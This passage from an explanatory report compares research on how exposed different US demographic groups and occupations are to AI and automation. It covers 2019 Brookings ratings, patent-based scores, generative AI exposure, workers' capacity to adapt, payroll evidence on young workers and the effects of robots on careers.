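The scores for men and women imply an overall average of about 0.09 rather than zero, probably because the analysis again combined two sets of employment data. A score of 0.04 is therefore slightly below average.

Young workers went from looking most exposed to least exposed largely because of food service, which had the highest rating of any field in January and the lowest score in November (−0.92). Men still looked more exposed than women because production, construction and transportation again scored above average in November. Clerical work, which had narrowed the gap between men and women in January, scored below average in November (−0.34).

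Both reports can be right, because they measured different technologies. A kiosk that takes orders counts towards the January rating for food service, but it adds nothing to Webb's score unless an AI patent describes something similar. The January ratings are also shares of tasks, while Webb's scores only rank occupations against each other, so the two reports cannot show whether a cook is more at risk from robots than an analyst is from AI. Webb's scores also don't distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. Muro and his co-authors concluded that earlier studies of automation, including their own, had probably obscured the distinct effects of AI.

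### Race and the older automation scores

A later study of automation in general supports the January findings on race. Broady, Booth-Bell and colleagues (2021) wrote *Race and Jobs at Risk of Being Automated* for the Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at Brookings. They used Frey and Osborne's probabilities of computerisation instead of McKinsey's ratings, and selected 30 large occupations that were likely to be computerised by that measure, such as cashier, cook and secretary. They found that 30 percent of Hispanic workers held these jobs, compared with 24 percent of Black workers, 23 percent of white workers and 19 percent of Asian workers.

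That is the same order as in January, even though the two sets of ratings differ for some large occupations. Frey and Osborne gave accountants a probability of 94 percent, whereas business and finance occupations averaged 14 percent in the January report. The matching order suggests that the ranking does not depend on McKinsey's judgements alone.

The gap between Black and white workers was only about one point, but it was wider among the safest jobs. Thirty large occupations with very low probabilities of automation, including teachers, nurses and chief executives, employed 14.5 percent of white workers, 11.6 percent of Black workers and 7.8 percent of Hispanic workers. This fits the January data, in which Black and Hispanic workers were more exposed partly because smaller shares of them worked in management and education.

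Broady and colleagues had to approximate some of the racial shares. When the government published shares only for a broad occupation, they applied the same percentages to every job within it. Their table has no column for Native American workers.

### Generative AI

Generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or computer code) changed the comparison between men and women. In *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work*, Kinder, Briggs and colleagues, including Muro (2024), used OpenAI data on which tasks GPT-4 could help people do in half the time. They found that 36 percent of women and 25 percent of men worked in occupations where generative AI could save half the time on tasks.

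Clerical work accounts for much of the change. Office and administrative support employed nearly 19 million people, most of them women, and was among the fields with the highest exposure and the greatest potential for full automation. In Webb's data, its exposure had been below average. AI patents of the 2010s were mostly about recognising and predicting things, whereas a language model can draft a letter, summarise a file or answer a routine enquiry. Construction and factory work, which had raised men's averages in both 2019 reports, had little exposure to generative AI.

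Kinder and colleagues left open whether exposure differs by race. White workers held a disproportionate share of some highly exposed jobs, while the racial makeup of bank tellers and human resources assistants was close to that of the workforce.

Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, compared exposure across racial groups using data on how people actually used AI. Anthropic had matched users' conversations with its chatbot, Claude, to tasks in O\*NET. The two researchers, from the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth, weighted each task by how often workers perform it and linked the results to a government household survey. White workers, and especially Asian workers, were more exposed than other racial groups. Women were more exposed than men in every group except Asian workers, although the difference was not statistically significant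 for Black or Native American workers. Thirty percent of graduates were in high-exposure jobs.

These results depend on who talks to a chatbot and why. College teaching accounted for 20 percent of the conversations, partly because the household survey combines 37 kinds of college teacher into one occupation. Some of those conversations may also have come from students. But Pew Research Center reached similar conclusions in 2023 using a different method, in which its researchers judged how relevant AI was to each kind of work activity. Half of workers without a high school diploma held jobs in Pew's least exposed category.

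Young workers had low exposure in these studies too. Indeed Hiring Lab (2023), the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that food service and other jobs with many workers aged 16 to 24 were generally less exposed to generative AI. People tended to move into more exposed work as they reached mid-career.

### The 8 percent rating for software developers

The rating for application software developers shows how quickly the January figures became outdated. It may well have been reasonable when McKinsey's analysts made it, because few systems could then turn a written request into working code.

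*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites software engineering tests on which the best AI score rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. According to Kinder and colleagues, GPT-4 could write and debug code without human oversight by 2024. They also noted that most of the industries most exposed to generative AI had ranked lowest for automation risk just a few years earlier.

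Part of this change had already appeared in Webb's patent scores. Computer programmers scored 1.96, far above average, but web developers scored −0.07, slightly below average. A more recent measure based on the OpenAI data puts web developers' exposure at 64 percent. That figure reflects how much time AI could save as well as what it could do alone, so it is not directly comparable with the 8 percent, but it clearly points to higher exposure.

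The effect on a group's average depends on how many of its members write software. If the January rating had been 60 percent instead of 8, every 1 percent of a group's workers in that occupation would have added about half a point to the group's exposure:

**1% × (60 − 8) = 0.52 points**

The average for Asian workers would have risen most, because they were so heavily overrepresented among software developers.

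### Capacity to adapt

Losing a job hurts some people much more than others. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, tried to measure this difference with an index that covers 356 occupations and almost 96 percent of the workforce. The index gives equal weight to workers' savings and other liquid wealth, how well their skills transfer to other jobs, the density of their local labour markets, and the share of them who are 55 or older, which lowers the score.

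The researchers compared this index with exposure to language models and found that the two tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.5. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million were in jobs with above-average capacity to adapt. Web developers ranked at the 97th percentile for capacity. Another 6.1 million workers were in the bottom quarter for capacity, mainly in clerical work. Secretaries and administrative assistants had an exposure of 59 percent and ranked at the 14th percentile for capacity.

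*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, the Brookings version of the study by Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), reports that about 86 percent of those 6.1 million workers, or 5.2 million people, were women. This is a stronger reason for concern about women than the exposure figures alone, because these workers have both a high chance of change and few resources for dealing with it. It also gives new importance to the clerical jobs that Muro and his co-authors had treated in January as offsetting men's exposure.

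The Brookings article has no equivalent figure by race. Like McKinsey's ratings, the index gives everyone in an occupation the same score, so it would not show any gap in savings between Black and white secretaries.

The evidence on education is mixed. Manning and Aguirre cite one study in which graduates' wages fell by 20 percent after they lost a job, compared with 3 percent for people who had not finished high school. They also cite a study in which workers with more education had smaller losses.

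Young workers generally raise an occupation's score, because the index counts only older workers as a disadvantage. This may be too optimistic, since the two researchers acknowledge that people who start work during a recession can earn less for years. The index also covers only people who lose jobs, so it leaves out those who never get hired.

### Jobs for young workers since 2022

The strongest evidence of a change for young workers is in hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues analysed payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They followed the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, and sorted occupations into five levels of exposure to language models.

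Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed levels fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three it grew by about 10 percent. The headline result comes from comparing the two:

**1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19 percent**

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with the rest, compared with a shortfall of 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Firms were hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs but were not dismissing more of them.

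The January finding about young workers rested largely on food service, which has little exposure to language models, so this result does not confirm it. ADP's sample contains relatively few restaurants, the main analysis leaves out part-time workers, and its youngest group starts at 22. The study therefore provides little evidence about the teenagers in fast-food jobs whom Muro was worried about. Total food service employment is also a poor test, because the pandemic hit the field so hard. Broady and colleagues listed cooks and waiters among the occupations with the largest job losses in 2020.

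Whether AI caused the shortfall is in dispute, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it did. They report several objections:

| Possible explanation or problem | What the payroll researchers found |
|---|---|
| Higher interest rates slowed hiring | Adjusting for this left the gap between the most and least exposed occupations at about 18 points |
| Remote work made firms reluctant to hire beginners | The gap shrank to about 15 points |
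| Exposed occupations employ more graduates, whose prospects may have worsened for other reasons | The gap shrank to about 9 points |
| The decline began before ChatGPT | Exposed occupations did lose ground after a pandemic boom, but by late 2022 they were back at their earlier relative level, and then fell about 17 points further |
| ADP's clients are not typical employers | From 2022 to 2024 the gap was 13 points in the ADP data and 2 points in the American Community Survey |

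Two of these problems are serious. Adjusting for education halves the estimate, and in the sample of firms that starts in 2021 the remaining effect is not statistically significant. The researchers argue that this adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn in college. That is possible, but their data are not enough to tell. The comparison with the national survey is harder to answer, since its 2-point gap is small enough to be chance. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their results, traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revised survey weights.

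Remote work is another possible explanation for the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, the economists Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of this link, but the payroll data do not support their finding.

In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers were graduates, employment grew in the least exposed occupations and fell in the most exposed. This difference appeared among workers up to the age of 30. Experience may therefore protect workers in these occupations less than it protects workers in occupations with more graduates.

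### Robots and careers

Counting jobs can miss some effects of physical automation, which the January ratings covered but the AI studies leave out. In the Brookings article *Robotization and occupational mobility*, Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026) studied whether industrial robots made it harder for people to move into better jobs. They used more than 18 million résumés from 2000 to 2017 to measure how often workers changed occupations, and combined these moves with local wages to estimate what a worker in each job could expect to earn over a lifetime.

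The researchers estimated each area's exposure to robots from its industries. Because places that adopt robots may be declining for other reasons, they used robot adoption in Europe to isolate the part of American adoption that came from advances in the technology. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered expected lifetime earnings in an area by about 1.5 percent, or $3,360. Lower wages made up two-thirds of the loss, and poorer chances of being promoted or moving to better-paid work made up the rest.

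Men lost more than women, which fits the January report. The results by education fit less well, because graduates lost about as much as other workers. One likely reason is that Petrova and colleagues measured the effect on whole local labour markets, including people whose jobs robots could not do. An accountant in a factory town may lose chances of advancement when the factory automates, even though the accountant's own rating is low.

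Workers with 6 to 20 years of experience lost the most. Those with up to five years lost less, perhaps because they could still change careers. The data end well before generative AI, so they are evidence only about robots.

### The 2019 findings, group by group

| January 2019 finding | AI patents, 2019 | Generative AI | Measured effects on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers without a degree were more exposed than graduates | Reversed | Reversed | Robots: similar losses at all levels of education |
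| Workers aged 16 to 24 were more exposed than older workers | Reversed | Reversed | AI: weaker employment at ages 22 to 25 in exposed jobs, cause disputed. Robots: smaller losses for new workers than in mid-career |
| Men were slightly more exposed than women | Repeated, with a clearer gap | Reversed | Robots: larger losses for men |
| Hispanic and Black workers were more exposed than white workers | Reversed | Reversed | No results by race |
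| American Indian workers had the second-highest exposure of five racial and ethnic groups | No figure | Small sample | No results |

The reversals for education and race have much the same cause. Graduates hold most of the jobs that involve writing, analysis and code, and white and Asian workers are more likely to hold those jobs. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns found that exposure also rose with education within racial groups, which suggests that schooling accounts for much of the difference between the groups.

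There is almost nothing to compare for Native American workers. Muro and his co-authors left them out of the November report, citing limited data, although in January they had published an average for American Indian workers from the previous year's edition of the same survey. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns included them and found much higher exposure among those with advanced degrees than among high school graduates, but the sample was too small to show a clear pattern across the education levels in between. Combining several years of the American Community Survey could produce a firmer estimate. Manning and Aguirre combined three years of another household survey when they had too few respondents in some occupations.
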